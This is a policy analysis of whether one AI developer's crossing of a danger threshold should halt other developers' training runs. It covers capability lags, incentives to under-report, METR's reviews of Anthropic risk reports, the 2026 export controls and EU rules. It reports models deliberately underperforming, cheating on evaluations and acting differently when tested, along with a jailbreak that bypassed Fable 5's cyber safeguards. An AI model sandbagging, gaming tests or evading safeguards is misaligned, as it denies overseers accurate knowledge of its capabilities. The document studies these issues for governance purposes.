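| Open-weight models in cyber, most of 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 |
| Open-weight models in cyber, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| Open-weight models in cyber, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |
| Open-weight models in general, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Chinese models in general, since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |

The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule, under which Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress, since the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year.

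Public benchmarks may further understate how far followers lag. The essay *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Followers would therefore probably take longer to reach a danger threshold defined by unpublished tests than their public scores suggest.

Some advantages also last. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models were never less than four months behind. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference. MiniMax and Z.ai still use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do most of the research themselves, despite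 what they learn from others.

Mertens and colleagues measured developer effects after removing progress shared by everyone, and these effects also suggest that some methods stay proprietary. But the regression gives each developer one effect for 2022 to 2025, so it can't show how quickly a particular advantage fades. An advantage that lasts six months could look permanent if the developer keeps replacing it with a new one.

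### What a halt would change

All these lags come from a period in which the leaders kept training, publishing and selling access to their models. Under a developer-specific halt, A stops training while B continues, so B's past lag behind A is a rough estimate of how long B would take to reach the capability at which A stopped. In cyber offence, that would be a few weeks to about five months between OpenAI and Anthropic, depending on the skill, and about half a year for the best open-weight developers, after which anyone could download a model with the capability. The capability could spread sooner if A's researchers leave for developers that are still training.

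A halt that also stops publication, as coordinated pausing would, prevents the capability from spreading through new papers. If A has released its model, withdrawing it from customers also stops B from collecting more of its outputs for distillation. If distillation is worth a factor of three, losing it would set B back by roughly six months to a year of ordinary progress. The real delay would probably be shorter, because B could still use outputs it had already collected or distil another company's model.

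Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview were a partial test of such secrecy. OpenAI nearly matched the model within weeks, and Moonshot took about the usual time. This gives little reason to expect secrecy to cause a long delay, though it doesn't show that secrecy is useless, because Moonshot could have learned from other strong models released over the summer.

A scale-wide halt would stop B's large runs too, but followers often need much less compute than the leader did. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of its more speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. A limit set at GPT-5's scale would therefore not have covered Kimi K2.5. To keep working, a scale-wide halt would have to lower its limit over time or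 restrict research on better methods, as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would. It would also have to cover post-training, because otherwise B could do with a finished model what Z.ai did with GLM-5.2.

The inference can also weaken over time. If B and other developers with as much compute as A keep testing their models and still fall short after the usual lag, A's result probably depended on something they don't have. In the probability model, three comparable failures on the day of the trigger cut the chance for B from 44 to 22 percent. Failures six months later would be stronger evidence that the threshold is hard to reach, because those developers would have had newer methods and more chances to learn from A.

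## Would developers report their models' capabilities accurately if a general halt depended on it?

If a developer's own report would trigger a halt, the developer has a reason not to report. The strength of that reason depends on who else would have to stop.

### Payoffs for a leader and a follower

Suppose developer A leads developer B, and they share a market worth 100 a year, with A earning 60 and B earning 40. Another year of training by either would double the market to 200. A finds that its model has crossed the danger threshold. If A doesn't report this, both keep training and keep their current shares, so A earns 120. If A reports it and halts alone, B overtakes A and takes three-quarters of the larger market, leaving A with 50. If both halt, A still earns 60 and B still earns 40.

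| What happens | A's yearly revenue | B's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps quiet and both continue | 120 | 80 |
| A reports and only A halts | 50 | 150 |
| A reports and both halt | 60 | 40 |

The figures are invented, but the ranking is plausible. A loses 70 by reporting if it halts alone and 60 if B has to halt too, so a scale-wide halt makes A slightly more willing to report.

The change for B is larger. If only A halts, B gains 70 from A's report, so it has good reason to test A's public models and publicise anything alarming. If both halt, B loses 40 from A's report and would rather nobody found out. A regulator therefore can't count on rivals to expose a hidden crossing under a scale-wide halt, although they are among those best able to recognise one.

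If one developer's crossing halts everyone, every developer has a reason to test late, put little effort into elicitation, or report a borderline result as negative. Once A has reported a crossing, B can also argue that it came from something peculiar to A's methods. In the two-run probability model, with a prior of 20 percent and a correlation of 0.5, evidence that A's recipe is ten times as efficient as most lowers B's probability of crossing from 44 to 34 percent. B doesn't know A's recipe, so a regulator should give this argument little weight unless B supports it with evidence it does have, such as test results from its own checkpoint.

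### When a developer would rather have the halt

B earns 40 if both developers halt. If both keep training, B earns its future share of a market worth 200, so it prefers the halt if it expects that share to fall below 20 percent. More generally, a developer gains from a halt when its share would otherwise shrink by a larger factor than the market would grow. This is most likely after A's model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, because the model could then widen A's lead.

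Expected harm makes the halt more attractive to a developer. If continuing exposes B to an expected loss of 20 from accidents and lawsuits, B prefers the halt at any future share below 30 percent. B might even exaggerate its model's capabilities, because under a scale-wide rule it could stop A by reporting that its own model had crossed the threshold. Regulators would therefore have to check reported crossings as well as denials.

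Expected harm can also lead A to report under one rule but not the other. Suppose that continuing exposes A to an expected loss of 70, and that halting alone removes only half of it because B goes on to build an equally dangerous model. If A nets 50 by keeping quiet, 15 by reporting and halting alone, and 60 by reporting when everyone halts, it would report only under the scale-wide rule. Leaders do sometimes ask for general restraint. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026.

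Marketing and fundraising also favour reporting strong results, since a model that can do dangerous work can usually do valuable work too. A developer that conceals a crossing risks liability if its model later causes harm. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. US securities law makes a company liable for misleading statements in such a filing, whether they make the company look better or worse. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on what current models had done.

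Some outsiders think companies overstate how much their models help their own staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to explain what its survey had asked and how long people had spent answering. *wunan's shortform* quotes METR's Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that an earlier figure, a median twofold gain among heavy users, was inflated. A company that exaggerates these gains could still understate how close it is to a danger threshold.

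### Understatement and weak tests

A low reported score may come from the developer's choices or from the limits of the test, and these need different remedies. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks METR was using when it tested Mythos Preview would take a person 16 hours or longer. METR therefore gave no precise estimates for models above that level. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently during it. An honest developer and an outside evaluator would both get these results wrong, so replacing the developer with an outside evaluator wouldn't help.

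An evaluator can check for some technical errors directly. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating, which can raise scores. METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" about whether the measurements might be misleading.

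The easiest way to show that a developer is understating its models' capabilities is to compare what it tells the public with what it knows internally. METR had a chance to do this with Anthropic in 2026.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

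METR read a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. Brinsa describes that version's central estimate of the acceleration as just below a factor of two, and says Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

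The evidence shows that the two versions differ but doesn't establish a motive. It was also unclear how large the acceleration was. In its separate October assessment of the company, METR estimated that it was about twofold but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

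A figure of 1.97 is below 2, so a verdict of "not yet" can be accurate and still leave out how close the result was. That omission matters a lot when inferring what B's model can do. In the two-run model, learning that A's model fell short lowers the probability for B from 20 to 14 percent, while learning that A's model is almost exactly at the threshold raises it to 31 percent. The two-run model fits the research threshold only loosely, because that threshold concerns a whole company's pace, but the same problem would arise with any threshold reported only as a yes or no. A rule could avoid this by requiring developers to report the estimate and its range along with the verdict.

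Anthropic's February report had a different weakness. Its finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff because models scored near the maximum on the autonomy tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR judged the evidence inadequate to show that the risk was very low, but still agreed that it was, because of its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so the review may have led to a correction.

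Anthropic has also volunteered damaging information. In its August report, it disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was favourably surprised by how much the company revealed voluntarily, but acknowledged that it might have left out the worst. All of these examples come from Anthropic, largely because it published long risk reports and let outsiders compare them with internal evidence. Outsiders have no chance to catch an understatement when a developer publishes little.

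### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model and its tests, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. These developers reported late or not at all even though the stakes were much lower than if a general halt had depended on their reports.

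Checking a report takes longer still. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report twelve weeks after the report came out. In the spring, OpenAI followed Mythos Preview 16 days later with a model that could complete the same network attack. If a halt had to wait for an outside review of A's report, B could have finished and released a comparable model before the review was published.

### Evaluators inside the company

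In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, and notes that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. For METR's assessment of research acceleration, which ran from mid-August to late October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Close access let them see scores for unreleased models and learn when employees had started using them, which no outsider could learn from public launches.

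METR's access was limited. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to run the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic also offered one METR team member a job during the process. The person declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

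Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Such estimates would help a regulator judge another developer's run, because if the model that crossed the threshold was unusually efficient, its crossing is weaker evidence about the other developer's model. Even full disclosure might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

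Redactions affected other reviews less. METR's Sato said that redactions to METR's GPT-5 report did not affect its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but made no redactions.

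Anthropic explained the November redactions by saying that rivals could use the information. That reason doesn't apply to a government body with a duty of confidentiality. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A halt rule could make such disclosure routine by requiring evaluators to give the regulator their unredacted findings.

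A deeper objection, from Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, so an auditor has little to audit. The objection applies more to some thresholds than others. An auditor can check whether a model completed a given network attack, but has to use judgement to decide whether AI has doubled the pace of research.

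Outsiders can also compare a developer's claim with other figures it publishes. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Such checks take little effort and don't need the company's permission, but a developer can prevent them by publishing fewer numbers.

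### Penalties, whistleblowers, common tests and rewards

In the payoff table, A gains 60 by keeping quiet under a scale-wide halt. A fine removes that gain only if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds 60. If the chance is 20 percent, the fine must be more than 300, which is two and a half times the revenue A would earn by continuing.

Existing penalties are far smaller. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it caps penalties at $1 million per violation and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving misleading information in response to a request. A 3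 percent fine on A's 120 would be 3.6, a small fraction of the gain even if detection were certain. The Commission's power to restrict a model's sale in Europe is a stronger deterrent.

Whistleblowers raise the chance of detecting a false report. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. If protections like these raised the chance of detection from 20 to 60 percent, the fine needed to deter a false report would fall from 300 to 100. The protections work best when someone inside knows the relevant fact, such as a hidden test result, and do little when a company never runs the test or its staff honestly disagree about whether the result is 1.9 or 2.1.

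If one body runs the same test on every developer's models, developers no longer control the elicitation or the wording. AISI came close to this in 2026 when it tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the same network attack task. But a developer still decides when to submit a model and which version to submit, and AISI's early results for Mythos Preview came from a checkpoint that Anthropic later replaced. A rule could fix the testing points in advance, for example at every doubling of training compute, and let the testing body choose from all existing checkpoints.

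A regulator could reward early disclosure, as US competition authorities do when they offer immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess. It could let the first developer to report crossing the danger threshold resume work first, or protect that developer from penalties for earlier mistakes. An independent retest would have to confirm the crossing before the developer received the reward. Otherwise, a follower that wanted the leader stopped could be rewarded for a false alarm.

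Shortening the halt may be simpler than raising the reward. If a three-month halt costs A a quarter as much as a year-long one, A's gain from keeping quiet falls from 60 to 15. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the necessary fine then falls from 300 to 75. The regulator could renew the halt after testing other developers' models.

### Discounting a developer's report

How much a developer's denial counts as evidence depends on how likely the developer would be to admit a real crossing. The table shows this for the two-run model, again with a prior of 20 percent and a correlation of 0.5, assuming that nobody reports a crossing that didn't happen. In the last column, A's crossing is certain and three other developers with matched compute say their models fell short.

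| Chance that a developer admits a crossing | Probability for B if A reports no crossing | Probability for B if A crossed and three others report no crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14% | 22% |
| 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 0% | 20% | 44% |

At 50 percent, the three denials together lower the probability for B about as much as one trustworthy failure would. They may count for even less, because developers that face the same rule are all likely to understate their models' capabilities. A regulator should therefore give less weight to a denial that would prevent a general halt than to the same statement in a voluntary report.

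An admission needs no such discount. If developers hide some crossings but never invent any, a reported crossing still means a 44 percent probability that B's model has crossed too. That probability may be higher if developers admit only crossings too large to hide, since it is 54 percent when A's model would have crossed with a thirteenth of its compute. False alarms weaken an admission. If a developer admits half its real crossings but also reports one in 5 percent of the cases where its model fell short, the probability for B drops to 35 percent. A regulator should therefore check a reported crossing most carefully when the developer reporting it would gain from the halt.

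A developer's failure to report can also be evidence that its model has crossed the threshold. Suppose developers whose models have crossed miss a reporting deadline half the time, and the others miss it a fifth of the time. If A misses the deadline, the probability that its model crossed rises from 20 to 38 percent, and the probability for B's run rises from 20 to 25 percent.

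## What evidence about other developers' models have governments and companies acted on?

No government or company is known to have halted a training run because another developer's model crossed a danger threshold. Their decisions so far concern who may use a finished model and with what safeguards. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models but not comparable ones. Two weeks later, after previewing an OpenAI model, it asked the company to limit the model's release. EU rules and company policies let developers draw conclusions about one model from another, but mostly to justify lighter duties or weaker safeguards.

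### The export controls on Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. A small group of partners got Mythos 5 for defensive security work, and the public got Fable 5, which had safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber requests. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive warned the White House that users could bypass, or "jailbreak", those safeguards. Officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". They pressed Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both versions under export controls.

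Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. It couldn't check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order didn't stop Anthropic from training new models.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One is a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground seems to require comparing a model with those of other developers. News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick "gave no basis" for why the restrictions were necessary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026),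 issued on the day of the order, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

Officials also gave the press reasons specific to Anthropic, which would not justify restricting another developer even if they were sound. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the warning. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with it.

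### Whether other models could find the same flaws

Anthropic replied that this ability was widely available, including in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

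A task that Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to distinguish Fable 5 from much weaker models. But the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was as dangerous as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Whether the comparison with GPT-5.5 was fair depends on how much of that ability the jailbreak unlocked.

Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the model's full cyber abilities, but Anthropic says the technique allowed only routine defensive work. If the Fox Business account is right, the relevant comparison was between Mythos 5 and other developers' models on hard attacks. If Anthropic is right, the case for restricting Fable 5 applied equally to GPT-5.5, which could find the flaws without a jailbreak.

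Dozens of security experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter. CyberScoop quotes them as saying Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" compared with other frontier models. They based this on daily use, not on a controlled comparison.

The government doesn't appear to have published a comparison either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is part of the same department (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, so Anthropic's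 account doesn't necessarily conflict with Kessler's.

### From Anthropic to OpenAI

The White House had no plan to extend the controls to other companies, according to a 13 June report relayed by DigitalToday. An official said the reason was Anthropic's refusal to fix the flaws. That explains why the government acted against Anthropic, but it isn't evidence that other developers' models were less capable or better protected. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly meant to leave even models with comparable cyber capabilities unrestricted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* records that some people suspected a political motive for the unexplained difference in treatment, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February.

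On 18 June, four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one developer, whether unrestricted models also had it, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. If it had, they wanted the results. They also asked whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters.

On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the updated model scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. The government left GPT-5.5-Cyber unrestricted, and the White House didn't respond when Axios asked why. The scores are weak evidence that the government treated the two models inconsistently, because CyberGym barely separates the leading models.

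Later that week the government asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Hiru News, relaying a CNN report, says OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos.

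This is the closest the episode came to a restriction spreading from one developer to another, but officials didn't have to infer GPT-5.6's abilities from Anthropic's model because they had already previewed them. They used Anthropic's model only as the standard of comparison. OpenAI had also been discussing the release with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the request may not have been a reaction to the export controls.

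OpenAI's published results partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest GPT‑5.6 model, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's April model, not the one under export controls. OpenAI also judged that Sol fell short of its "Critical" threshold for cyber, because Sol found bugs and building blocks for attacks in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but never produced a complete working exploit on its own. The government was therefore asking for limits on a model that OpenAI had placed below its own highest danger threshold.

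Both restrictions were short. On 26 June, the day OpenAI began its limited release, Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he says the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and he had found the safeguards appropriate. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. OpenAI announced on 7 July that GPT-5.6 would go on general release on 9 July, following further tests by CAISI. The government did not cite the capabilities of other developers' models as a reason for ending either restriction.

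Sources disagree about how voluntary OpenAI's restraint was. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework for early government access to new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's procedure. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would bring another developer's model under it.

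Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable approach. The government could publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary category of the export control list. The control would then cover every model with those features, whoever made it, and developers could check their own models in advance. It would still only control access, so a developer could keep training a model that it wasn't free to export.

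### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice has a rule for relying on one model's assessment when judging another. The European Commission (2025) published the code as a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, allows a developer to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well enough with a reference model that has already been through the assessment process.

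The provider then doesn't have to publish a summary of the new model's risk report and can skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the developer can demonstrate that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them.

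To claim this status, a provider needs comparable benchmark results and enough knowledge of the models' architecture and other traits. It usually has that knowledge only about its own models. If developer A has shown that its model is safe and developer B's model gets the same scores, B normally can't rely on A's assessment, because B doesn't know how A built its model. Requiring this knowledge as well as benchmark results is well founded, because in data-filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, models with nearly the same general scores differed greatly in their knowledge of biological threats.

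The code also defines a broader category, the "similar model", which a provider assumes to have "materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances" based on whatever public or private information it has. Another developer's model can qualify. The definition doesn't say how similar two models must be or how to measure similarity, so it wouldn't solve the similarity problem in Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing proposal.

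These provisions let a provider infer that a model is safe. The AI Act also has a rule for inferring danger, which requires much less evidence. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP count as posing systemic risk. Nobody has to test the model first or cite another developer's result. The provider must then assess and reduce risk, but the rule doesn't require a halt.

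Like any inference from compute alone, the rule can miss capable models. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5's general score, but Epoch AI estimates that its compute falls below the limit.

A's crossing could still affect B's duties under the code. Signatories have to collect "model-independent information", which the code defines as information that isn't tied to one model but can inform risk assessment across several. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists trend projections and expert consultation among the ways to gather it. News that a comparable developer's model had crossed a danger threshold would seem to qualify. Signatories also agree to continue developing a model, or to release it, only if they judge the risks acceptable. B could therefore be obliged to stop its own run partly because of A's result, but B would judge the risks itself, and the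 code doesn't make A's crossing decisive.

### Company policies that refer to competitors

Under their safety policies, companies use evidence about rivals mainly to decide when they may relax their safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table summarises the versions of these frameworks in force in October 2025.

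| Company | What it compares | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether another developer has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower the safeguards it requires |
| OpenAI | Whether another developer has a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its safeguards, but must stay more protective than the other developer |
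| Google DeepMind | Whether public models with weaker security have much the same capabilities | It may adjust its security level |
| Meta | Whether a catastrophic scenario would occur without this particular model | The model may not count as critical |
| Microsoft | How much the model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | It may rate the capability lower |
| Amazon | How much the model adds to public research and existing tools | The model may not count as crossing the threshold |

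Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses require different evidence. OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released such a model. Anthropic could act if another developer was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so it could rely on a forecast about an untested training run. Anthropic's original 2023 policy had allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments.

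Both companies attach conditions to lowering their safeguards. Anthropic has to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI has to announce the change publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The reasoning behind the clauses is that if anyone can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, strict safeguards on an equally capable model prevent little harm and drive away customers. Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable but doubt that companies can establish the facts. A company would first have to show that the rival's model had crossed the threshold, which it may struggle to do even for its own. Published scores may come from tests that aren't comparable, or may exaggerate what the model can do. The company would also have to show that the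 rival's safeguards were weaker, but rivals keep some safeguards secret and outsiders can't detect all of them from a model's behaviour.

Even if a developer knew exactly what a rival's model could do, lowering its own safeguards in response could add to the total risk. An attacker may not know about the rival's model, may have trouble switching to it, or may get further by using both models. Harms such as bad health advice grow with the number of people exposed. The case for lowering safeguards is even weaker for loss of control, because if each model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the second could roughly double the overall chance.

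Small increases in risk can also compound. If six companies relax their safeguards in turn, and each accepts a 10 percent increase over the total risk it finds, the total rises by 77 percent (1.1^6 = 1.77). Williams and colleagues also warn of a faster decline in safeguards, in which one careless developer gives all the others grounds to lower theirs at once.

A competitor clause gives developer B a reason to argue that developer A's model is just as capable as its own, whereas a general halt triggered by A crossing the danger threshold gives B a reason to argue that its own model is nothing like A's.

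Anthropic made an argument of the second kind in June 2026, when it said its safeguards reduced Fable 5's risk to about that of models already on the market. It has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One of the four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. Amazon's technique would score low on that criterion, since every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. A jailbreak's score would also fall as other developers' models improved, even if the jailbroken model remained just as useful to an attacker.

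## How strong must the evidence be to halt a run that has not been tested?

How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad it would be to halt a safe run compared with letting a dangerous one continue. If the two mistakes are equally bad, a regulator should halt B's run once it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If letting a dangerous run continue is 20 times worse, a 5 percent probability of danger is enough.

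### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a run will produce a model past the danger threshold. Halting a safe run costs C, which includes the developer's lost revenue and whatever good the model would have done. Letting a dangerous run continue costs H, the harm that a halt would have prevented minus the cost of the halt. A regulator who halts expects to lose (1 − p)C, and one who doesn't expects to lose pH. Halting is the better choice when

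pH > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

The cut-off is 50 percent if H equals C, 20 percent if H is 4C and about 5 percent if H is 20C.

Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a disease that a patient may not have. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill and needs quick treatment. But they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy, because it is very toxic.

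Nobody can measure C and H precisely for a training run. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that even in medicine, researchers haven't agreed on how to determine the cut-off. But any standard of evidence implies a ratio between C and H. A regulator who insists on 95 percent certainty that a run is dangerous treats halting a safe run as 19 times as bad as letting a dangerous one continue. The usual standard in civil courts, "more likely than not", implies that the two mistakes are equally bad.

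In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) argues that such familiar standards have little to do with the amount of evidence that would maximise social welfare. That amount depends on how well a standard deters harmful acts and how many harmless ones it discourages. A halt rule should therefore also take account of the safe runs that developers never start because they fear a halt.

H counts only the harm that halting B would prevent. If A has already released its model, an attacker can use that one, so halting B prevents less harm. A's crossing can therefore raise p and lower H, so a regulator should estimate both again after it. H also shrinks if other developers with similar models are free to continue.

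### When another model's crossing can change the decision

In the two-run probability model, A's crossing raised B's probability of crossing from 20 percent to between 44 and 65 percent. The table shows what the decision rule recommends at each probability.

| H relative to C | Cut-off | At 20% | At 44% | At 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Continue | Continue | Halt |
| 4 times | 20% | Either | Halt | Halt |
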